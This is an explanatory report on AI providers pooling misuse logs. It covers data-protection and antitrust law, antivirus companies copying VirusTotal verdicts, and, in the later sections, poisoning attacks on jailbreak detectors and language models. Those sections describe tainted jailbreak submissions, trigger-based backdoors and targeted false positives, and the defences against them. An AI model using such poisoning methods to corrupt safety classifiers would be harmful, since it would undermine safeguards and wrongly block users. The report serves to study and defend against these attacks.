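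Removing the account name would not take the conversation outside data protection law, because the telephone number still identifies someone. Removing the number too might be enough. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, that data stripped of names can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key linking it to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. It is difficult to guarantee that a recipient can't identify anyone from free text, because people describe their jobs, streets and relatives, and a filter that catches telephone numbers will miss many of these details.

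Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. The French company reviewed the chat to stop fraud on its own service. Training its own fraud classifier is closely linked to that purpose, but training a competitor's classifier in another country is less so. The company's case for the latter would be much stronger if it had told users about the pool before they wrote anything.

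**Legitimate interests.** The company also needs a legal basis for processing the data. Consent is unlikely to work because few fraudsters would give it. The most likely alternative is legitimate interests, which has a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, listed detecting fraudulent content as an example of a possible legitimate interest in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models.

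Necessity is the harder step. If a classifier learns equally well from the scam message alone, the company has no need to send the part about the illness. If synthetic messages work as well as real ones, it may have no need to send the conversation at all. In the last step, regulators would ask what the user could reasonably expect. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud people has little reason to object to measures against fraud, but a trainer preparing a course on recognising scams might, and the pool would contain conversations from both. Both have a legal right to object to the processing.

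The company also has a sounder argument if it describes its purpose as protecting its own service rather than fighting crime in general. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, that a social network cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent and prosecute crimes, because that purpose is unrelated to its business.

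**Sensitive data.** The user's remark about an illness is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other matters. Legitimate interests are not enough for sharing such data, and the company would need one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The exception for data the user has made public does not cover a private chat. In the same 2023 case, the Court said that if a company collects a set of data as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive items, the stricter rule applies when even one item is sensitive. The practical solution is to remove such passages before sharing. This loses little useful training data from a parcel scam but a great deal from messages involving hate speech or self-harm, where the sensitive detail is often what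 made the message unsafe.

**Data on criminal offences.** A company may process personal data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The Court has applied this rule to information about criminal proceedings that had not yet established any offence. It is less clear whether the rule covers a private reviewer's suspicion, but labelling an identifiable person's data "fraud" seems close to what it covers. A label such as "breaks rule 4 on deceptive messages" describes a breach of contract, though a regulator would probably disregard the wording if everyone in the pool knew what rule 4 meant.

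**Transfer abroad.** The French company may send data to American organisations certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed. If the organisation running the pool is not certified, the company can use the Commission's standard contract, but must then assess whether American surveillance law undermines the contract's protections. Under either route, the transfer is still unlawful if the company has no legal basis for sharing the data.

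The user can ask the company to erase the conversation, for example if the company no longer needs it or had no right to process it. The company may refuse in some cases, including when it needs the data for a legal claim. If it agrees, it has to tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In a pool with six members, one request could lead to six deletions, counting the contributor's own copy, or seven if the pool keeps a central copy. Lantern lets only the uploader delete a signal, which would work here only if members had kept no copies of their own.

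Deleting the text leaves any classifier already trained on it. The legal position then depends on whether the classifier itself contains personal data.

### When a trained classifier counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers. The model counts as anonymous if the probability that someone could extract the personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the probability that someone could obtain the data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

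A safety classifier returns a score, so unlike a chatbot it cannot output the Lyon user's telephone number. But the score may still reveal that a particular conversation was in the training set, and if the classifier was trained on flagged messages, this shows that a company once suspected the author. The Board expects regulators to consider how well a model resists such attacks, so membership inference tests are directly relevant to a classifier's legal status. Regulators will also examine the developer's records, and if a developer cannot show how it concluded that a model is anonymous, they may decide that it has failed to meet its obligations.

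If the classifier is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the original training was unlawful. If it is not anonymous, the rights of the people in the training data extend to the model. A regulator that found the training unlawful could fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. A company that receives a classifier is expected to make reasonable checks on how its developer obtained the data. Training jointly without moving the conversations would avoid the transfer abroad, but the same anonymity test would apply to the resulting classifier.

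### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The amendments would state explicitly that developing and running AI systems can be a legitimate interest, though organisations would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people whose data they use. They would also write into law the principle that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. Sensitive data left in a training set by accident would no longer automatically make the training unlawful if the developer had tried to keep it out and removed any it found. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to shield the data instead.

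These amendments would help the French company whose filter missed a mention of illness. They would help less with a pool of hateful or sexual messages, because it would be collecting sensitive data on purpose. They would leave the rule on criminal offences largely unchanged.

A separate, temporary law has let messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material despite EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. Legislators passed it in 2021 and extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. The Commission then proposed extending it for two more years. The law matters to some of Lantern's members, but whether or not it is in force, it has little effect on a pool of chatbot logs, because it covers services people use to communicate with one another, not with a chatbot. AI providers have to justify their scanning under the GDPR.

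### Why competitors fear American antitrust law

Under American antitrust law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, and the outcome depends on the details of the exchange. A company that loses can owe private plaintiffs three times the damage they suffered.

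A collection of jailbreaks contains no pricing information, but a fuller pool of misuse logs could reveal more than its contributors intended. Monthly counts of flagged messages would help a competitor estimate how many customers a company had and what they used its product for. Complete conversations would include the model's replies, which rivals could use to copy the model through distillation unless contributors removed the replies or strict rules prohibited such use.

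A different problem arises if one provider bans a reseller of access to its model and five others do the same because of a shared list of suspected accounts. The reseller may claim that the six agreed on a boycott. Lantern's requirement that each company investigate and decide for itself therefore has some legal value and also protects innocent users.

Legal uncertainty may deter lawful sharing. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more. A researcher who notices an attack wants to call a counterpart at another company that day, but a legal review can take long enough to make the call pointless. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will review a proposed collaboration, but this is even slower, often taking months. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew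 their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The argument is plausible, but many of the people making it have a stake in whether it is accepted. A developer that would rather not share for commercial reasons can blame antitrust law. The Just Security article discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill the article recommends.

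### What the Senate bill would exempt

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect two or more companies that exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", provided they do so in good faith and only to deal with that risk. Assistance includes data, software and staff. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill on 23 July.

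Six kinds of risk are covered:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it poses a significant threat to national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above
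- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Jailbreaks that extract instructions for a biological weapon would clearly qualify. A warning that someone had planted manipulated examples in a training set might also qualify, because the definition of unauthorised access includes manipulated data. The parcel scam and most hate speech, harassment or sexual abuse of children would not.

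The word "exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the activity may serve another purpose. Companies that pooled all their misuse logs to train one general safety classifier could lose the protection even for the part about weapons. They would do better to keep a separate pool for the covered risks. If they lost the protection, the ordinary law would apply to them, as it does today, but the loss would not itself make the larger pool illegal.

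The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release of AI systems, if the companies first notify the Department of Justice in writing. Much of the controversy is about this second exemption, which has little to do with misuse logs.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. The exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices or costs, so the banned reseller could still sue. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

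Supporters have tried several legislative routes. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered similar wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, for a House companion to the Senate bill. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

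### The case against an exemption

Many antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them whether AI companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would pass rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the large AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

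These objections are strongest against agreements to slow releases, which restrict output and so resemble what antitrust law exists to prevent. The Chamber did not ask about sharing jailbreaks or logs. The argument that no exemption is needed is in one respect stronger for that kind of sharing, because it is probably already lawful. Lantern and the Forum both operate without a special exemption for AI. Just Security itself accepts that existing law presumably allows some sharing about AI security risks.

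In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Opponents of an exemption for AI developers can argue that a similar statement on AI would be quick and sufficient. Supporters reply that such a statement would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and that Congress still found it necessary to pass a cybersecurity exemption in 2015. That law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave company lawyers a text to rely on. Guidance would probably remove most of the doubt about a pool limited to jailbreaks and attack methods. A pool that included account lists or whole conversations would raise harder questions, several of which the bill also leaves open.

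The 2015 law also has a privacy rule that the Senate bill lacks. Before sharing information about a cyber threat, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The bill's internal controls restrict what a recipient does with the data, but the bill does not require the sender to remove names, telephone numbers or remarks about an illness. An American company could qualify for the antitrust exemption while sharing far more about its users than the exchange required.

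## Antivirus companies that copied one another's false alarms

Lantern and the Frontier Model Forum publish too little for outsiders to trace a mistake from one company to the next, but the antivirus industry has left a fuller record. Since 2004, antivirus companies have pooled suspicious files and their verdicts on them through a service called VirusTotal. In 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab announced that it had deliberately put false verdicts into this pool and that rivals had adopted them.

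### How VirusTotal pools files and verdicts

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans it with more than 70 programs, called engines, from different companies. An engine compares the file with signatures, patterns that identify known malicious software (malware). Many engines also apply looser rules, called heuristics, to catch new malware. The uploader and the companies behind the engines see every verdict, and the companies "use results to improve their own systems", according to VirusTotal's *How it works*.

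A company whose engine found nothing in a file can therefore learn that its rivals flagged it, and obtain a copy. The company is supposed to analyse the file itself, but adopting the rivals' verdict is much quicker. Antivirus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of files a day in 2010.

Product tests gave companies another reason to copy. Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl described the problem in *On the way to better testing*, published on Securelist, the company's research blog. Computer magazines liked cheap tests with as many as a million files. Testers could check only some of the files by hand, so they classified the rest partly by how many antivirus engines flagged them. If ten companies wrongly flagged a harmless file, an eleventh that correctly left it alone looked worse.

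Kalkuhl objected to companies relying on rivals' verdicts without analyzing the file further, but not to consulting those verdicts as a first step. If ten companies identify a file as the same type of malware, an analyst knows where to start.

### Kaspersky's twenty harmless files

A German computer magazine had first tried the idea with a single file. It created a harmless program, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the program to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

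Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files. It added a false detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

The words "up to" matter because several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, as ESET pointed out in its reply, *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). ESET, a rival, had flagged none of them. At least one company had only marked the files as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner.

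The ten files without a false detection could have served as a comparison, because if other companies had flagged those too, heuristics would be a better explanation than copying. Kalkuhl gave no figures for them, and conceded that aggressive heuristics had probably caused some of the detections. The experiment is good evidence that copying happened, but it doesn't reliably show how common it was. Kalkuhl also admitted that other companies' verdicts had sometimes influenced Kaspersky's own.

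ESET raised the possibility that the false verdicts had also spread beyond the files Kaspersky had labelled. At least two products had reportedly flagged another simple program, built with the same tools and settings as Kaspersky's files, and may have done so because they had derived a general rule from the planted detections.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without planting a verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. The laboratory replied that seven products flagged them. A week later, half of all the products flagged them, although Dr.Web never had. The first seven alarms seem to have been ordinary mistakes that other companies then copied. This evidence is weaker than Kaspersky's because it rests on Sharov's recollection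 of a test from more than three years earlier.

Kaspersky and ESET soon settled most of their differences. In their joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, they agreed that scanning a file with many engines is useful before a detailed analysis but cannot replace it.

### The disputed campaign of doctored files

Kaspersky announced its experiment and gave the files to journalists. In August 2015, Reuters reported a separate and much more serious accusation by two anonymous former employees, who said the company had secretly sabotaged rivals for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013, partly to punish those that copied its work. Its engineers had allegedly inserted malicious code into copies of common, legitimate files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would block the genuine files too.

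Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and its sources disgruntled. It said that its only such experiment was the one in 2010, which used files that nobody needed. It also said that it had been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded doctored files to VirusTotal. It told Reuters that this led it to misclassify files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. The accusation did not convince Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky.

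Attacks of this kind did happen, whoever was responsible. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began blocking an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a utility tool. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

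An attacker copied legitimate files, added fragments of the patterns that antivirus engines search for, and uploaded the copies to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft's automated system took the doctored copies for malware and generated a signature from the clean part of a file, so the signature also matched the genuine program on customers' computers. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that a partner company that had copied a signature made the same mistake.

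Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, had told staff not to look for the culprit. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin that October. Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was behind them.

### Why copied verdicts look like agreement

Suppose two companies each wrongly flag 5% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.25% of harmless files (0.05 × 0.05). If the second company copies the first, both will flag 5%. Anyone who assumes the errors are independent will therefore underestimate the shared false alarms by a factor of 20.

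The difference matters to anyone who treats agreement between companies as proof that a file is malicious. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and each company detects 90% of the malicious ones.

| Files flagged by | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One company | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two independent companies | 81 | about 2 | 97% |
| One company and another that copies it | 90 | 45 | 67% |

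The third row is no better than the first, although every file in it has two votes.

Even occasional copying does damage. If the second company copies a share c of the first company's verdicts and judges the rest independently, both wrongly flag a harmless file with probability

0.05 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.05].

With c at 10%, this comes to about 0.73%, nearly three times the rate for independent companies.

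Antivirus products can also make the same errors without copying one another. Some companies license their engines to others, and *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, includes verdicts from 11 products that use the BitDefender engine to some degree. Companies with separate engines can rely on the same shortcut, such as treating any program with disguised code as suspicious, even though legitimate developers also disguise code to protect it from imitators.

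### What the industry changed

After the attacks of 2013, Microsoft required partners that shared files to attest to where they had obtained them. Its automated system also stopped counting other companies' detections towards a malicious verdict. Some of Microsoft's signatures had matched clean files by accident, so it changed them to require an exact match with a file's hash. It also joined other companies in a working group on the problem.

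AVG, a Czech antivirus company, set up filters for doctored files. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to trust a competitor's verdict.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) barred companies from copying others' signatures without examining the files themselves. To receive antivirus results through VirusTotal's programming interface, a company also had to contribute an engine, and new engines needed certification or an independent review. Requiring an engine prevents a company from taking verdicts without offering any, but a contributor can still copy. VirusTotal relied on users to report copying, which is hard to see from outside.

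VirusTotal later addressed false alarms by collecting examples of legitimate software. Developers whose identity VirusTotal has verified can upload their own programs, and it alerts any antivirus company whose engine flags one of them, according to VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners*.

Antivirus companies still have an incentive to copy one another's detections. VirusTotal (2025) offers companies that contribute engines a free "feed of blindspots", which presumably lists files that their own engines missed. The feed is valuable to companies that analyse the files, but it also makes it easy to add detections without analysing them.

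Engines' verdicts also remained strongly correlated after the reforms. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 14,423 files for more than a year from August 2018 and recorded the daily verdicts of 65 engines. In one group of six engines, any two gave almost identical series of verdicts for about 98% of the files. Six votes from this group are therefore worth much less than six independent ones. Some of the agreement is expected, because about half the files had no detections from any engine on the first day, and good engines should agree about real malware.

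Researchers who build malware datasets have changed how they count verdicts to account for this copying. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that counts matching labels from related products as one vote. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) labelled a file malicious only if at least five products with no known relationship to one another had flagged it. These methods depend on knowing which companies are related, and they do not remove errors that unrelated products share. *AndroTruth* (2025) notes that tools that combine verdicts may then spread a mistake instead of correcting it.

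### Keeping track of misuse labels

AI providers that pooled misuse logs could make the same mistake with the parcel message described earlier. Suppose provider A's safety classifier flags the message and a reviewer confirms the label "fraud". Provider B imports the label without reading the message. Provider C uses the same purchased classifier as A, which also flags the message, and nobody at C checks the result. The pool now shows three votes for "fraud", but only one person has read the message and one classifier has scored it.

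To prevent this, the pool should record which contributor assigned each label and when, which classifier or model produced it, whether a person reviewed it, and whether that person had already seen someone else's verdict. Microsoft's requirement that partners attest to the source of their files is a simple version of this. Since these records could reveal which company's service a flagged user had used, the pool's operator could replace company names with codes and keep the key.

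The pool can then count a label and its copies as one. In the example, B's label adds nothing to A's, and C's adds very little. If C's reviewer later reads the message and independently chooses "fraud", the pool gains a second opinion.

Contributors may not admit to copying, so the operator should also look for signs of it. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), which examined scanners of web addresses, suggests two. A copier's labels follow the original's pattern after a delay, and they match in detail as well as on whether an address is malicious. A provider that always chose the same subcategory of fraud as A, two days later, would deserve a closer look. Neither sign is conclusive, because two careful reviewers can agree and one can work more slowly.

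A recipient should also examine an item before adopting its label, much as Lantern requires a review before a company closes an account. This protects against both dishonest and mistaken labels. The review would be more independent if the pool hid existing labels until the recipient had recorded its own.

To check whether contributors follow this rule, the operator could plant a few harmless messages with false labels, as Kaspersky did, and remove them before anyone trains on them. Contributors would have to agree to such tests in advance. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* once prohibited using the service "to prove or disprove a concept" or to bait another company, which seems to rule out an experiment like Kaspersky's.

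### Where a message differs from a file

An antivirus analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and see what it does. If the program encrypts documents and demands a ransom, the analyst has strong evidence that it is malicious, whatever other companies think. This is why Sharov could say that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled by tests like Dr.Web's.

Some misuse labels can be tested in a similar way. For example, a provider can try a suspected jailbreak on its own model. But no test can show what the user who asked for the parcel message intended. A second reviewer of such a message can only add another judgement, not verify the first, so the pool should keep both labels when they differ.

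Mistakes about files are also easier to notice than mistakes about messages. Microsoft's customers called to complain when its product blocked their printer software, and Batchelder traced the cause in about six hours. A user whose harmless message is labeled "fraud" in a pool will usually not know, and so will not complain.

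## Poisoning a jailbreak detector that learns from attacks

In 2013, attackers uploaded doctored files to VirusTotal, relying on antivirus companies' automated systems to turn them into signatures. A safety classifier that keeps retraining on newly caught abuse has a similar weakness, because attackers write part of its training data. Researchers studied this problem in spam filters long before chatbots existed.

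### Spam filters that learned to block ordinary mail

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. It learned from mail its users had already received, and gave each word a score between 0 and 1. If S is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and H the share of legitimate messages that do, then

score = S / (S + H).

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a rare word appears in two of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, would also start at 0.09, but the same attack would raise its score only to 0.16. SpamBayes adjusted these scores for rare words and combined them into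 a score for the whole message.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the filter's users would always label the attacker's mail as spam. Even with correct labels, spam that contains the vocabulary of ordinary mail teaches the filter to classify ordinary mail as spam. When the researchers added 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. But the attack messages were very long, so a limit on length would have exposed them. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together.

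In a narrower attack, the attacker tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's decision in 60% of cases.

The researchers also tested a defence that measures the effect of each message before accepting it for training. They trained one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compared the two on 50 further messages. They did this five times with different samples. On average, adding a message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every broad attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

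The defence failed against the narrow attack because the damage affected a message that had not yet arrived, and none of the 50 test messages resembled it.

### How Rapid Response works

Researchers have broken some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that providers react quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to stop them all in advance.

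The provider first finds a jailbreak that got past its classifier, for example by checking the chatbot's replies afterwards. A language model then writes many variants that keep the jailbreak's style but ask for other harmful things. The provider retrains the classifier on these variants together with harmless messages, which is meant to teach it to recognise the method and not just the one prompt.

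Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three chat models. Given one example of each kind, the best version of the method reduced the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants of each kind. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

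Rapid Response would suit a pool well, and the Frontier Model Forum's rules seem to let members use shared jailbreaks for it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses the method in its safeguards for more capable models.

The method works only after someone has noticed an attack, so it offers little protection where a single harmful reply could do great damage. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how the system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

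### Eighteen tainted submissions

Huang and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless examples or any labels, much like the spammer in the 2008 study. Each submission also had to work as a jailbreak, because otherwise the system would not have collected it.

The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on 6,000 examples. Half were harmless messages from real users. The other half were variants that a language model had written from 900 collected jailbreaks, about 3.3 for each. Eighteen tainted submissions therefore produced about 60 training examples, a poisoning rate (the share of the training set that the adversary controls) of 1%.

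The tainted submissions caused the variant-writing model to produce harmless text. The system labelled this text unsafe because it came from a jailbreak, and the classifier learned to treat whatever the texts had in common as a sign of abuse. By choosing the texts, the attacker could control which harmless messages the classifier would block.

| What the attacker targeted | Harmless messages flagged in the target | Harmless messages flagged elsewhere |
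|---|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| Questions written in HTML, the code of web pages | 100% | Below 0.3% in each other format |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | Below 2% in each other format |
| Five academic subjects, attacked one at a time | 77.8% on average | 4.7% on average |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of these messages. The results varied by subject, from 47% for school biology to 98% for professional law. Another attack made the classifier flag at least 95% of harmless messages that mentioned one company's chatbot but fewer than 20% of those that mentioned a rival's. Most contributors to a pool would be competitors, so they could have a commercial motive for such an attack.

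Broad damage was harder to cause. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary harmless messages in four test sets, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a classifier trained on clean data. Huang and colleagues also found that a poisoning rate of 1% could make the classifier miss most harmful requests that an attacker had prepared in a certain way.

### Why an overall accuracy test misses narrow damage

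A provider would quickly notice a classifier that blocked 40% of ordinary messages. It could easily overlook one that blocked only messages in HTML.

Suppose the provider tests each new classifier on 10,000 harmless messages, ten of which are in HTML. A clean classifier with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 100 of the 10,000. A poisoned one flags all ten HTML messages and about 100 of the others. Every customer who sends HTML then gets a refusal, but the false positive rate rises only to about 1.1%. The same classifier's rate would often differ by 0.1 percentage points between two random samples of 10,000 messages.

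Tests on jailbreaks would not reveal the problem either. Huang and colleagues trained each classifier until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out examples of each kind of jailbreak, so the poisoned classifiers appeared to detect jailbreaks well.

### Screening submissions and hardening the variant writer

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. One used a small language model to inspect each submission before the system wrote variants of it. This screen wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean submissions. It missed 10.3% of tainted submissions overall and 24.1% of the type that was hardest to detect.

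In the main experiment, the screen would reject about 34 of the 882 clean jailbreaks and let through about two of the 18 tainted ones. Losing 34 clean jailbreaks seems tolerable, because the remaining examples would probably cover the same methods. But an attacker could still get 18 tainted submissions past the screen by sending about 175, which a provider might notice if it counted rejections by account.

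Cleaning tainted submissions worked less well than rejecting them. When the screening model tried to remove the malicious part, it deleted the entire text in 35% of the cases it had correctly detected and left traces of the attack in 56%.

The other defence replaced the variant-writing model with one that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. In the attack on professional law, the false positive rate fell from 98% to 0%, but this result comes from one target and one style of attack. The researchers wrote their attacks by hand and did not adapt them to either defence. They cautioned that an attacker who did adapt could do much better, and cited other work that had already defeated Meta's model.

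A more general defence is to rewrite all training examples before use. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite each example with similar harmless texts as a guide. This reduced the average success rate of five attacks on four chat models from 74.6% to 30.7%. However, steering text towards harmless content could ruin the unsafe examples that a safety classifier has to learn from. Plain paraphrasing would avoid that problem and might also protect flagged users' privacy, but it reduced the success rate only to 41.0%.

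### One compromised contributor

In the Rapid Response experiment, the attacker was an outsider whose submissions reached the training set only through a language model that wrote variants of them. A contributor to a pool may be able to bypass that model by uploading finished training examples, and hardening the model does not help in that case. Huang and colleagues confirmed that examples placed directly in the training set could also corrupt the classifier.

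If a contributor supplies 5% of the training data and an adversary gains control of that entire share, the poisoning rate is 5%, or 300 examples in a training set of 6,000. This is five times the rate in the narrow attacks and equal to the rate in the broad one. A single employee or a stolen password might be enough to give the adversary control, even if the contributor's management is honest.

A contributor's share can also grow after it uploads its data. Suppose it supplies a share s of the submissions, and the variant-writing model produces k times as many variants from each of them as from other submissions. Its share of the variants is then

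sk / (sk + 1 − s).

With s at 1% and k at 10, this is 9.2%. A system might well treat submissions this unequally, because the rarest attacks need the most variants. Peng and colleagues wrote 1,000 variants for each kind of jailbreak, even when they had seen only one example of it. With six kinds of jailbreak and one example of each, a contributor that supplied one example would control a sixth of the variants. Other contributors that copied its labels would increase its influence.

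Contributors may also be able to supply messages labelled safe, which neither the spammer nor the outsider could do. Nelson and colleagues noted that control over both kinds of label would allow stronger attacks. The pool's operator could prevent this by accepting only unsafe examples from contributors and taking safe ones from a source it trusts.

### Whether the number or the share matters

A larger pool dilutes poisoned samples with more honest data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that dilution gave much less protection than it would if the damage depended only on the poisoning rate.

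Researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in the training text that were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 planted documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

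The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing chat models, as a developer of a safety classifier would. They trained the models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the number of clean ones.

Souly and colleagues studied hidden reactions to a trigger, not a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general quality and found that the share does matter there. They corrupted part of the training text of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss grew roughly as

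Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Diluting the poison makes ε smaller, so it reduces this kind of damage.

A large pool should therefore offer some protection against attacks that aim to make a classifier worse overall, but perhaps very little against attacks that target a narrow group of messages. Neither study tested safety classifiers. Huang and colleagues used training sets of 6,000 examples, so their results do not show whether 60 poisoned examples would do the same damage among 600,000.

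Clean data can sometimes strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 mislabeled handwritten digits that carried a small mark. The classifier then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 9.8% of marked digits of other kinds. When they added 9,000 clean digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

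According to the researchers, the poisoned examples alone could link the wrong label to either the mark or the kind of digit, and the classifier mostly learns the link to the kind of digit. Clean digits of the same kinds rule out that link, so the classifier learns to react to the mark. The researchers found the same effect in language models, though they still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

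This matters for a pool because an operator might train a trial classifier on a new contributor's data, find nothing wrong, and accept data that causes harm only when mixed with everyone else's. Each company's logs also tend to have a recognisable layout, which could act as the mark even if nobody intended it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

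### Limits per contributor

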